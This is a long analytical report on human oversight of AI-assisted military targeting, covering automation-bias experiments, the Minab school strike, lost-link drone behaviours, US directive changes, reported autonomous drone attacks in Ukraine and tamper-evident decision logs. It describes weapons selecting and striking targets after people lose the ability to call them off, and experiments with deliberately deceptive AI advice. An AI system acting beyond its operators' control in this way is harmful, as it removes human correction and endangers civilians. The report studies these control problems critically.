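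If a second detector with the same error rates also flagged the vehicle, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the probability would rise from 27% to 87%. But if both detectors work from the same blurred picture, they may make the same mistake, and the second flag adds little.

The display also affects what the operator knows when deciding. An operator whose screen shows "hostile" in red knows much less about the risk of killing civilians than one whose screen shows "27 in 100", even though the detector ran the same analysis for both.

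### Experiments on trust and reliance

An experiment on calibrated trust has to include wrong advice, because a person who always agrees with the machine looks excellent as long as it makes no mistakes. Automation bias shows up when the machine errs and people do worse than they would have without its advice.

In the 2010s US Army researchers tested whether people judge a machine's advice better when they can see the reasoning behind it. Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed that a display should show what the machine is doing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain that is. Mercado and colleagues tested this in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016), using a program that recommended plans for a group of unmanned vehicles. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of information, and in three of every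 eight the program's preferred plan was wrong. With more information, people used the program better and trusted it more, without taking longer or reporting a heavier workload. They could also find the errors by comparing the plans with the commander's intent and intelligence reports.

More information can also make operators' decisions worse. In *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias* (2016), Wright and colleagues had people guide a simulated convoy with help from a route-planning program that was right 66% of the time. Participants who saw the program's reasons rejected its bad suggestions more often than those who saw none. But a third group, who also saw how recent the underlying information was, did worse and showed more automation bias than those who saw only the reasons. The researchers attributed this to ambiguity, since participants couldn't tell from a date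 whether a route was safe. Showing operators the age of data helps only if they know what to do when it is old.

Users also differ in how much they rely on AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. Participants received advice from a supposed human analyst or AI system and could change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course might therefore turn soldiers who distrust AI into soldiers who rely on it too much. The study doesn't prove this, because it trained no one and only compared members of the public who already differed in what they knew.

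Nancy Cooke, Nathan McNeese, Mustafa Demir and colleagues studied teams of three people, or two people and a program, that flew a simulated drone as pilot, navigator and photographer and coordinated by text message. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (2018) compared ten teams that had a program as pilot, ten with a novice human and ten with an experienced member of the research staff. Teams with the program did as well on whole missions as those with a novice but processed targets less efficiently. Teams with the experienced pilot did better than both on most measures.

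Later experiments in the series introduced failures, with a researcher secretly playing the synthetic pilot for about twenty teams. Sometimes a display stopped working or the pilot behaved strangely, and in one mission a simulated hijacker made the pilot send false information about the drone's destination. McNeese and colleagues reported in *Trust and Team Performance in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2021) that trust in the pilot fell over time, and that the worst-performing teams trusted it least. Some loss of trust was a sensible response to a pilot that kept failing. The correlation doesn't show whether distrust harmed the teams' work or poor results led to distrust.

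In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) had 17 people watch a drone flight in virtual reality and decide whether each object on the ground was a target. A coloured marker showed an AI's opinion. Participants were right in 87% to 90% of cases when the AI was right. When it gave deceptive advice, their accuracy fell to 50.2% with a fast AI and 61.1% with a slow one. The researchers call the result with the fast AI "blind compliance", but people who followed a false marker blindly would have been wrong nearly every time, not half the time. The slow AI was also more accurate, so speed may not fully explain the difference.

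Baker and colleagues also simulated teams by combining individual answers. Under deceptive advice, teams of eight reached 74% accuracy with the fast AI and 100% with the slow one. A simple majority vote among eight independent people who are each right 61% of the time would reach only about 73%, so the 100% score probably depends heavily on how the researchers weighted answers by reaction time. They are still right to warn about shared errors, because adding more people to approve a target helps much less if the same false marker has misled all of them.

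These percentages don't predict error rates in combat. In the virtual-reality task, 40% of the objects were targets, compared with 2% of the vehicles on the invented road, and participants couldn't steer the drone for a better look. Soldiers have more training and more at stake than the participants did, but they may also be exhausted or under pressure from superiors to produce results. People were better at catching mistakes when they had independent evidence and time to use it, neither of which a longer explanation can replace. This finding is more likely to carry over to combat than the percentages are.

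### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The reported causes concern old data and how it got into a list of targets, and do not include jamming or a forged message.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Satellite images showed a fence and a separate school entrance by 2016, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls and a football pitch. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, reports that US analysts recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. That database still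 listed the site as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces.

Accounts of the data's age differ. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that CNN's sources described much of the intelligence for the opening strikes, including the data on the Guard facility, as more than ten years old. NDTV cites a New York Times report that officials had used a seven-year-old satellite picture that did not show the school. Both can be true, since a database entry and a picture may have different dates. But a seven-year-old picture would date from about 2019, after the painted walls and the football pitch had appeared, so its age alone wouldn't explain why nobody saw a school.

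Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's targeting systems flagged some Iranian records as outdated and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of them said the commanders did so for "expediency". Analysts had updated mobile and more threatening targets first, leaving many fixed sites unchecked. Because the opening strikes relied on so much old data, the flag may have been common, and people soon stop noticing a warning that appears on many targets. A commander also can't tell from an "outdated" flag that the building may now be a school.

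AI's role is less clear. Pentagon investigators found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with flawed intelligence and outdated images, according to *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times. Maven helped to generate and prioritise targets during the operation, but The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* says that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software caused the error, according to Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175*. The company may be right about where the error began, but after the strike it built tools to look for inconsistencies and gaps that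 human reviewers had missed in the original intelligence. This suggests that software could have done more to expose the conflict between the records.

The published accounts describe two different human failures. If staff assumed that Maven's output was sound and didn't check it, that was automation bias. If commanders instead saw the machine's warning and disregarded it to save time, that was closer to ordinary recklessness or negligence. Both may have happened, with different people responsible for each.

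No official account settles the matter. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* reported that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible, but that investigators did not yet fully understand how the outdated data had reached Central Command, which runs US operations in the region. President Trump at one point blamed Iran without evidence, according to WBOI's *New report details airstrike on Iranian school* (2026). Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026) reported that Democratic senators demanded the findings within a week in July. In October a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing, while The Straits Times reported that senior officials wanted to hold the report until after the November elections.

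The detailed explanation therefore comes mainly from anonymous officials. Several outlets repeat Bloomberg's investigation, so they don't independently confirm it. The claim that the note never reached the main database is better supported because CNN and Bloomberg both reported it, although their reporters may have spoken to some of the same people.

Death tolls also differ. Airwars (2026), an organisation that tracks civilian deaths in war, identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children. In April the prosecutor of Minab County gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a fetus, and said it replaced an earlier total of 168. Reports from March gave at least 165 (Michigan Public (2026)) and at least 175 (The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026)). Iranian state media put the dead at 168 children and 14 teachers. The prosecutor treated 168 as the earlier count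 of everyone killed, so some reports may have mistaken that total for the number of children. The counts of 156 and 157 deserve the most weight because investigators checked them against identified people.

### Approval without checking

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives, that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. Oliverio (2026) reported the hearing in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. In that title, "authenticate" means confirming that the system has identified a target correctly, not checking who sent a message.

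The Pentagon holds that people make the targeting decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said that AI helps staff process information quickly while humans keep the final authority over what to attack and when, according to The New Indian Express. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force, but it governs weapons, and Maven is decision-support software. Cooper's statement doesn't answer the witnesses' concern, because a commander can have the authority to refuse every target but lack the time to check any of them.

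According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), US and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, with Maven's help. If rechecking one target took an analyst two hours (an invented figure), rechecking 1,000 in a day would take 2,000 hours of work, or about 83 analysts on duty at all times. Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, though officials later refilled a few posts. Other staff check targets too, so the comparison is only rough.

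Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may be unable to keep up. This explanation is weaker for Minab than for a moving convoy, because a school doesn't move and analysts had years before the war to correct its record. The rush in February removed a last chance to find a mistake that was already in the record.

Some military researchers share the witnesses' concern. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the US Army Research Laboratory, start from the premise that pressing a button because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, is not an acceptable level of control. They also adopt requirements under which people must be able to evaluate and monitor a system's reliability. An officer can't do that from a list of targets with no record of how often earlier recommendations were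 wrong.

### Explanations or trained handlers

Many AI systems are opaque. Engineers can inspect every number inside a detector and still be unable to explain why it classified a particular vehicle as a truck. Some people want systems that explain their outputs, while others think thorough testing and well-trained users are enough.

An explanation can expose an error in a particular decision, even when the detector has an excellent record. If the display highlights the part of the picture that most affected a vehicle's label, and that part is a tarpaulin, the operator has a reason to look again. The frameworks that Madison and colleagues review therefore call for technology that is transparent as well as reliable. But an explanation can sound convincing without reflecting the calculation that produced the label, and Wright and Steyvers's experiments show that extra information can make people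 trust wrong answers more.

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that soldiers should initially treat autonomous and opaque systems much as they treat dogs, and regard themselves as "handlers" instead of users. Nobody can inspect a dog's reasoning, but a handler who has trained with the dog can learn what it does well and what confuses it. Wood acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect and wants armies to drop the parts that don't fit machines. He thinks it helps by keeping clear lines of responsibility to the human handlers.

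Wood treats trust as more than reliability, drawing on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who distinguish trust in performance (is it capable and reliable?) from moral trust (is it sincere and ethical?). A system might reliably find and hit enemy vehicles without ever taking account of nearby civilians, while one that strikes less reliably because its safeguards sometimes stop it might be more ethical. Testers who counted only hits would wrongly favour the first system.

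Applying the dog-handler model to targeting software raises two problems. A dog doesn't change overnight, but a software update can change how a detector behaves while its screen looks the same. Handlers also learn from mistakes they can see, whereas someone who approves targets from a headquarters may never find out who was in the building. Without that feedback, even long experience teaches little about when the system is wrong.

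Minab shows a limit of both approaches. According to the published accounts, the decisive error was in a database entry that a person could read, not inside an opaque model. Neither explaining the model's calculations nor knowing how it usually behaves would have corrected the entry. Planners needed to see the entry's date, its source and the analyst's conflicting note.

A detector's tested error rates in present conditions are probably more useful to the operator than an account of its reasoning, because the operator can use them to work out that only 27 of every 100 flags are right. But those rates apply only to the version that the army tested. If the army relies on handlers, it will have to repeat the tests and the training after every substantial update and tell handlers what their strikes actually hit.

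## What a weapon does when it loses contact with its operator

When a weapon loses its link to its operator, the operator can no longer correct a wrong label or call off an attack. What happens next depends on how the weapon's makers or the unit flying it programmed it to respond, which is called its lost-link behaviour.

The weapon first has to detect the loss. The control station commonly sends a short signal every second or so, and the drone starts its lost-link routine if none arrives within a set time. A short time limit causes false alarms, because ordinary noise can wipe out several signals in a row, but a long one may start the routine too late. In the ambulance example, the drone is 20 seconds from impact, so it would hit before a 30-second limit ran out.

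### Six programmed responses

A drone that *returns* flies to its base or to where it last had contact. The army gives up the attack but may keep the drone, and the link may recover on the way. People near the target are safe, but the crew has to receive a drone carrying a live warhead. Many cheap strike drones can't return because their batteries only last one way. Returning also depends on navigation, which the enemy may be jamming too, and a drone that flies straight home can lead the enemy to its crew.

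A drone that *waits* circles until the link recovers. This uses fuel, gives air defences more time to shoot and may let the target escape. Civilians are fairly safe while it circles. Programmers also have to choose a second response in case the fuel runs low before the link recovers.

*Landing* suits a surveillance drone that its unit can collect. A strike drone that lands behind enemy lines gives the enemy a warhead and perhaps the secret keys stored in its equipment. It also endangers anyone who finds it.

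*Self-destruction* keeps the enemy from capturing the drone, but the army loses it and the blast can kill people below. Programmers can reduce the risk to people by storing a map of open ground where the drone can destroy itself, as long as it can still determine its position accurately. If the charge fails, an unexploded weapon remains on the ground.

*Continuing to a target already approved* lets the attack go ahead, so the enemy gains less from jamming. The risk to civilians depends on how much can change before impact. A bridge won't move in ten minutes, but a bus may be crossing it by then. A truck may have driven off, and the drone may home in on the vehicle that was behind it.

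*Searching for a new target* is the most useful response for an army whose links the enemy keeps jamming, because a drone that loses contact early in its flight can still destroy something. It is also the most dangerous response for civilians, because no person has looked at the target. On the hypothetical road, where 27 of every 100 flagged vehicles are hostile, a drone that attacked the first vehicle it flagged would hit the wrong one nearly three times in four.

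Weapons that search for targets without an operator are older than modern AI. CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) describes the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile, which the US Navy fielded in the early 1980s and never used in combat. It flew towards a ship's estimated position and, if it found nothing there, searched the area that the ship could have reached since launch. For a target moving at speed v for time t, that area is

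A = π(vt)².

A truck travelling at 15 metres per second could be anywhere in an area of about 0.3 square kilometres after 20 seconds. After 20 minutes the area is about 1,000 square kilometres, because multiplying the time by 60 multiplies the area by 3,600. The number of other vehicles that a searching weapon might encounter grows with the area.

This problem helped end a later American project, the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System. Engineers developed it after the 1991 Gulf War to hunt mobile missile launchers. It could fly up to 70 miles and search 62 square miles for anything that matched its library of approved targets. It passed its tests, but Pentagon leaders never fielded it because they thought the risk of unintended attacks was too high, especially in larger or longer searches. A data link could have solved the problem, according to CNAS, but would have raised the cost and created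 new vulnerabilities.

A weapon's search for targets is much less dangerous where there are no civilians to hit. CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, lay in deep water, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo at hostile ones. CNAS rates its risk of unintended attacks as extremely low, because friendly submarine crews knew where the minefields were and the mine did not attack surface ships.

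Programmers can combine responses. For example, a drone could continue its mission if a commander had approved a fixed target within the last five minutes, and otherwise circle for ten minutes and return. But someone has to choose these settings for each mission, because a drone with a factory setting of "continue" will continue whether it is over a trench or a market.

### What silence means

The most important setting is whether an attack can go ahead when no message arrives. In the earlier calculation, a link with a 30% risk of jamming delivered a message in time with a probability of 0.69. The effect of that figure depends on which message has to get through:

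| | Approval rule | Veto rule |
|---|---|---|
| Message that has to arrive | "Attack" | "Break off" |
| Result if it is lost | No attack | The attack goes ahead |
| Result of 69% delivery | 31% of justified attacks are blocked | 31% of cancellations fail |

The percentages are equal, but they usually represent different numbers of attacks. Suppose an army plans 1,000 attacks, of which 950 are justified and 50 would hit the wrong people, and the operator judges every one correctly. Under an approval rule, the bad link blocks about 295 justified attacks, and no wrongful attack takes place. Under a veto rule, all 950 justified attacks go ahead, along with about 16 wrongful ones. The approval rule blocks 19 justified attacks for every wrongful one it prevents. A better link reduces both numbers but leaves this ratio unchanged.

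The ratio depends on how well the army chooses its targets, so a veto rule becomes more dangerous as target recognition gets worse. If only 27% of the 1,000 planned attacks were justified, as in the invented road example, the approval rule would block 84 justified attacks and the veto rule would let 226 wrongful ones through.

Counting attacks doesn't show which rule is better, because blocking an attack can also lead to deaths. A missile launcher that survives may fire at a city the next day. The comparison also assumes that operators review each attack carefully. If they approve everything on the screen, an approval rule protects civilians only when the link is down and they can't approve anything.

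Jamming blocks attacks when a weapon needs its operator's approval to strike, but not when it may strike unless the operator vetoes the attack. Armies that face heavy jamming therefore have a military reason to switch from approval to veto, even though a veto is least likely to reach the weapon under those conditions.

Both rules can apply to a single flight. In the ambulance example, the commander must approve the attack before it can begin. Once the drone has the order, only a cancellation can stop it, so a veto rule applies for the last 20 seconds. A report that a human approved every target doesn't show whether anyone could stop the weapon afterwards.

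One remedy is to make permission expire. Suppose the control station repeats its permission every 2 seconds, and the drone breaks off unless it receives at least one copy in the last 6 seconds before the strike. If each of the three copies has a 50% chance of arriving, permission gets through 87.5% of the time without jamming and about 61% of the time with the 30% risk of jamming. The army then loses 39% of its justified attacks instead of 31%. In return, an operator who notices the red cross before those 6 seconds begin can call off the attack by no longer sending permission, which jamming cannot prevent. The drone must still be able to turn away that late, and a fast missile may not be able to.

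### The clause on lost communications in Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of the main US policy, set a requirement for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned craft. Such weapons attack only targets that an operator has selected. Developers had to design them so that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" they would not select and attack anything that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could therefore continue to an approved target but could not search for a new one. On a plain reading, a weapon that did not meet this requirement could still go ahead if two under secretaries and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff approved it before development and again before fielding.

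The clause does not appear in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 text, but two other provisions cover many of the same cases. A semi-autonomous weapon is now exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. A drone that hunts for new targets after losing contact has such a mode, so it would need senior approval. Weapons must also complete their attacks within time, area and other limits consistent with what commanders and operators intended. A weapon that can't do so must break off the attack or get further input from the operator, and with the link down it can only break off.

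But the 2023 provision depends on whether the weapon is within its limits, not on whether it has contact with its operator. A drone that loses contact while still inside its approved area and time can continue operating. Testers could also check the 2012 clause directly, by cutting the link and seeing whether the weapon attacked anything new. The 2023 text has no equivalent and mentions "communications degradation" only in a list of possible causes of failure.

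Other changes affect what happens when contact fails. Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, points out in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that the geographic limit is new and means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also notes that the 2012 directive let a supervised defensive weapon skip senior review only if people were present at the site or on the craft, where they could shut it down by hand. The 2023 text drops that condition, so supervision may now depend entirely on a network.

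Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) criticises the removal of several references to "control", including a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties. A Pentagon official told the organisation and others that the change was for technical accuracy, because people had asked how "control" differed from "judgment". The new text still requires protection against interference by unauthorised parties, so that complaint is more about wording than substance. A stronger criticism is that the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". A war with heavy jamming is a likely occasion for such a waiver, and is also when lost-link behaviour matters most.

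The presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, and that period ended on 3 September. There appears to be no public report of a new version, but the Pentagon may have issued one without publishing it, so it is unknown whether it met the deadline or restored a rule on lost communications. The White House also ordered a yearly review, which *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes as the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Gallego credits the 2023 directive with ensuring that weapons have geographic limits and allow for termination. Those are the provisions to look for in any new text, because they partly serve the purpose of the missing clause.

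### American and British plans for less human selection

The Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes future systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, which could make veto rules more common. According to NDTV, the doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". The published extracts don't specify which actions AI would initiate, and these could range from turning a camera to launching a missile. If they include attacks, the person monitoring could only veto them, and couldn't do so after losing contact with the weapon. With a completely autonomous weapon, people would have no veto even while the link worked.

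The doctrine also warns commanders not to rely too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds them responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of attacks whatever tools they use. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them.

The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Whether the second claim is true even of present systems depends on what the Pentagon counts as AI. CNAS describes two American air-defence systems, Patriot and Aegis, that have had automatic modes since the 1980s in which they can select and attack targets while people supervise. The Pentagon may regard these systems as older automation rather than AI.

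Britain is having a similar debate. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in June that defence officials were considering ending the requirement that humans always choose targets. One official argued that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". That argument is weak by itself because an enemy's indifference to a safeguard doesn't show that dropping it would help Britain. Jamming is a better reason to drop the requirement. Semafor notes that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when Russian jamming prevents direct human control, and an army that insisted on approving each target could not carry out those attacks.

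In *Autonomous military targeting*, published by the British group Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) objects that the plans threaten human control and that the Ministry of Defence fails to record civilian harm. The lack of records would matter even to a supporter of the change, because without them ministers couldn't tell whether drones that choose their own targets kill more civilians than drones that people direct.

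### Two reported attacks without an operator

Ukraine used ten "Terminator" drones to find and attack targets with no human in the loop, according to a report published on 10 June 2026. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* says he described drones that had lost their communications link, relied on onboard AI and reportedly killed Russian soldiers. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, places the attack in a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and gives a toll of at least two combatants.

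Neither article cites confirmation from the Ukrainian or Russian armed forces. Kokhanovskyy makes drones, so he has a commercial interest in saying they work well. Such a test is plausible because the technology exists, but the number of dead and the AI's part in selecting them come from his account. He said of the method, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead" in the chosen area. If that is accurate, the planners protected civilians mainly by choosing a place where they expected none, and the test would reveal little about whether the drones could distinguish a soldier from a farmer.

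There is more physical evidence in the Russian case. In July 2026 a drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, in southern Ukraine. The wreck contained cameras and a chip from the US company Nvidia, but apparently no antenna for contacting an operator. Ukrainian air-defence commanders concluded from this that the drone had guided itself. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but that it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians.

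The deaths and the recovered parts are better established than the conclusion about autonomy. A missing antenna would show that nobody was steering the drone or could have called it off, but not that the drone selected its own target. A drone can fly to a fixed place by comparing camera pictures with a stored map, as cruise missiles did long before modern AI. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But if they chose that particular petrol station, the drone was flying to a target they had approved, and software that looked for propane tanks only guided the last part of the flight.

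By his account, the people died because the drone hit a building on the way, so better target recognition might not have saved them. If the drone had no antenna, it never lost contact, because its builders had decided before the flight that no later message could change what it did.

### Deciding before launch

Some military writers argue that humans should exercise judgment earlier when links are unreliable. An article in War on the Rocks, a US defence publication, argues that policy should emphasise the judgment of the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed, because American forces may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. In practice, the commander sets limits on place, time and type of target. A weapon ordered to "attack self-propelled guns in this valley before noon, and otherwise return" needs no link after launch.

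The effect of a time limit can be calculated. Suppose that civilian vehicles enter a search area at random, once every 30 minutes on average. The chance that at least one enters within t minutes is

1 − e^(−t/30).

This probability is 15% for a five-minute search and 86% for an hour-long search. Choosing a remote valley lowers the rate of arrivals. Limiting the type of target helps only if the software can recognise that type, and a self-propelled gun is easier to distinguish from an ambulance than a truck is.

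*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a formal way to make such decisions, modelled on the advance care directive, in which patients set out what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. An *advance control directive* would likewise authorise a weapon's actions for periods when people can't follow events. Devitt is mainly concerned with speed, because people can't hurry careful reasoning to keep up with a machine, but the same method could cover a weapon that has lost contact with its operator.

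Before signing the document, people would have to work with the system in development, simulation, exercises and trials until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets and that humans would be accountable for its use. Simulations would slow down very fast systems so that people could examine each decision, and speed up slow ones, such as underwater surveillance craft, so that people stayed attentive. Devitt offers a method but does not specify the legal requirements, prohibitions or operating limits that a particular directive would need.

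The medical comparison has two weaknesses. First, patients accept risks for themselves, whereas a commander's directive puts other people at risk, such as passengers in an ambulance, who have not agreed to it. Second, when a patient's condition differs from what the patient foresaw in the directive, a doctor at the bedside can ask what the patient would have wanted, but a drone that has lost contact with its operator has nobody to interpret its instructions.

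The main objection to deciding in advance is that circumstances can also change after launch. Refugees may fill the valley by ten even if it had no civilians in it at dawn. The law requires people to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is protected, but nobody can do that without a working link to the weapon. Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, only the inputs from before launch remain relevant to liability. When operators provide those inputs, they have shown the software what a type of target looks like but have not seen the object it will attack. They may also be unable to verify afterwards what it hit.

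Ayeza Areej, a Pakistani researcher writing in Homeland Security Newswire, warns that a weapon can also change after deployment if it keeps learning from new data. The commander's confidence then comes from tests of an earlier version, and the enemy can feed the weapon misleading data. Areej says neither of the two reported drones kept learning in this way. An army can avoid the problem by switching off learning during missions, but the weapon then adapts more slowly.

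These objections are strong against long searches in populated areas but much weaker against a two-minute flight to a gun position that an operator has just seen. Limits set in advance can reasonably replace contact only while the facts behind them are likely to stay true. A planner who can't say how long that will be has no basis for choosing the time limit. That choice also matters when assigning blame.

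### Letting a person back in

In the Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop*, the law professor Eric Talbot Jensen and the law student Carolyn Sharp assume that states will field fully autonomous weapons. They want designers to build in "reentry" pathways through which a human can take back the decision. They illustrate the need with the Soviet officer who declined to report a false warning of an incoming missile attack, although his computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

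Jensen and Sharp see three problems to solve. People tend to defer to machines that are usually right, so armies would have to actively encourage them to intervene. Commanders must remain able to control a weapon or at least switch it off. Jensen and Sharp think commanders who can't do this can't be held responsible for a weapon that goes wrong. States also need a way to deal with a person who intervenes mistakenly. That person should not be blamed for a bad result if the intervention was justified in the circumstances, but should be if they wrongly made things worse.

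Under the second position, the lack of an off switch excuses commanders. An army that wants to avoid blame could then have less reason to install one, unless superiors also have to answer for choosing a weapon without one.

Operators can already retake control of autonomous systems when they have time and a good link. Patriot and Aegis can return quickly to human control. Devitt describes the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance vessel whose operators take over by remote control when it needs to avoid a collision. They have time to do this because the vessel moves at walking pace. An operator wouldn't have time to take over a drone in its final dive.

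Jamming blocks re-entry just as it blocks a cancellation, so a weapon with a pathway for re-entry still needs a safe lost-link behaviour. Designers can, however, choose where the human decision takes place. CNAS suggests including points for human observation and guidance at intermediate steps where they are feasible and useful. A drone could send its picture from outside the jammed area and wait there for permission to enter. If it then needs 90 seconds to reach the target, the operator's decision is about 90 seconds old at impact instead of an hour old, though much can still change on a road in that time.

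The threat of punishment for mistaken interventions could also discourage the interventions that Jensen and Sharp want. An operator who stops a justified attack has visibly overruled a machine with a good record, while one who lets a wrongful attack continue can say that the machine recommended it. To avoid favouring inaction, an army would have to examine failures to intervene as closely as mistaken interventions and judge both by what the operator's screen showed at the time.

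## What is recorded and what investigators can reconstruct

Investigators can judge an operator by what the screen showed only if someone saved it. Accountability therefore depends on a record that people examine months or years after the decision. Like a command sent to a drone, this record can be lost, altered or misunderstood. Investigators usually can't get it again, because the drone no longer exists and the display has changed.

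### The contents of a decision record

For the drone and the possible ambulance, a usable record might contain the following (all the details are invented):

| Item | Example | What investigators can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | A picture of the vehicle, labelled "military truck" | Whether the operator had a reason to doubt the label |
| Age of the data | Camera took the picture at 14:03:08; it arrived at 14:03:10 | Whether the operator was looking at the past |
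| Software and model version | Detector 4.2, installed that morning | Whether the army had tested this version |
| State of the link | No reply to 4 of the last 10 commands | Whether the operator could expect a cancellation to arrive |
| Human action and time taken | "Attack" sent at 14:03:25, after 15 seconds | Whether there was time to check anything |
| Later action | "Break off" sent at 14:03:48; no reply | Whether the operator tried to stop the attack |

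The record has to include both the screen and the data behind it. Investigators who had only the detector's scores (0.52 for "military truck" and 0.43 for "ambulance") might conclude that the operator ignored a strong sign of an ambulance, when in fact the designers had left that sign off the screen. They could not learn of that omission from the screen alone.

Engineers who know the exact model version can run the same picture through the same detector and see whether they get the same label. The record should also include information from before the flight: the area and time limits the commander set, the lost-link behaviour someone chose, and any warning about the link that morning.

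### A log that exposes later changes

People who fear blame have a motive to edit a record. A tamper-evident log lets others detect such edits, though it can't prevent them. It uses a cryptographic digest, a fixed-length number that a computer calculates from a message. The same message always gives the same digest, and changing one character gives a completely different one. For the digests in common use, nobody knows a practical way to find a second message with the same digest.

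The log works as follows:

1. It begins with an agreed starting value.
2. When something happens, the software combines the previous digest, the time and the new message, and calculates a new digest from all three.
3. It stores the time, the message and the new digest as one entry.
4. Every so often it sends the latest digest to someone outside the unit, who keeps it.

In symbols, where H is the digest function,

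digestₙ = H(digestₙ₋₁, timeₙ, messageₙ).

A toy version of H can be worked by hand. It multiplies the previous digest by 7, adds the seconds from the time and a number for the message, and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts at 500. The number for the first message is its score without the decimal point, 52, while "attack" is 11 and "break off" is 12. For the first message, 7 × 500 + 10 + 52 = 3,562, so the first digest is 562. Suppose someone later changes the score from 0.52 to 0.92 to make the detection look more certain than it was.

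| Entry | Original digest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 14:03:10, "military truck, 0.52" | 562 | 602 |
| 14:03:25, "attack" | 970 | 250 |
| 14:03:48, "break off" | 850 | 810 |

If the forger changes only the score, the first entry no longer matches its stored digest of 562. If the forger also replaces 562 with 602, the second entry fails the check, because its digest depends on the first. The forger can recalculate the whole chain so that it is consistent again, but it then ends in 810, and whoever received 850 on the day can see that someone has rewritten it. Without that outside copy the chain proves very little, since anyone who controls the entire log can rebuild it. (With only three digits a forger could also tinker until the chain ended in 850. A common real digest has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so this is hopeless.)

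A real digest of that kind is only 32 bytes, so even a link too weak for video can usually carry one. Jamming can still block it, so the last seconds before impact are the least protected part of the log, although investigators may need them most.

### What an intact chain leaves open

An unbroken chain shows that nobody has changed the entries since the outside copy left the unit, but the entries can still be false, just as an authenticated message can be.

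It also doesn't show that the log is complete. If someone deletes the last entry in the example, the first two still fit together, and only the outside copy of 850 reveals the loss. Some events never enter a log, such as a telephone call in which a superior tells the operator to hurry. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst's note about the Minab school was in a separate tool, so even a flawless log of the official target database would have missed it.

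It is even harder to establish what the operator understood. If fifteen seconds passed between the label and the order, the operator may have spent them looking carefully or mostly talking to a colleague. A very short time is better evidence than a long one. Two seconds is too short to read a ten-page file, but having the file open for longer doesn't prove that the operator read it.

### Lost memory, wrong clocks and closed files

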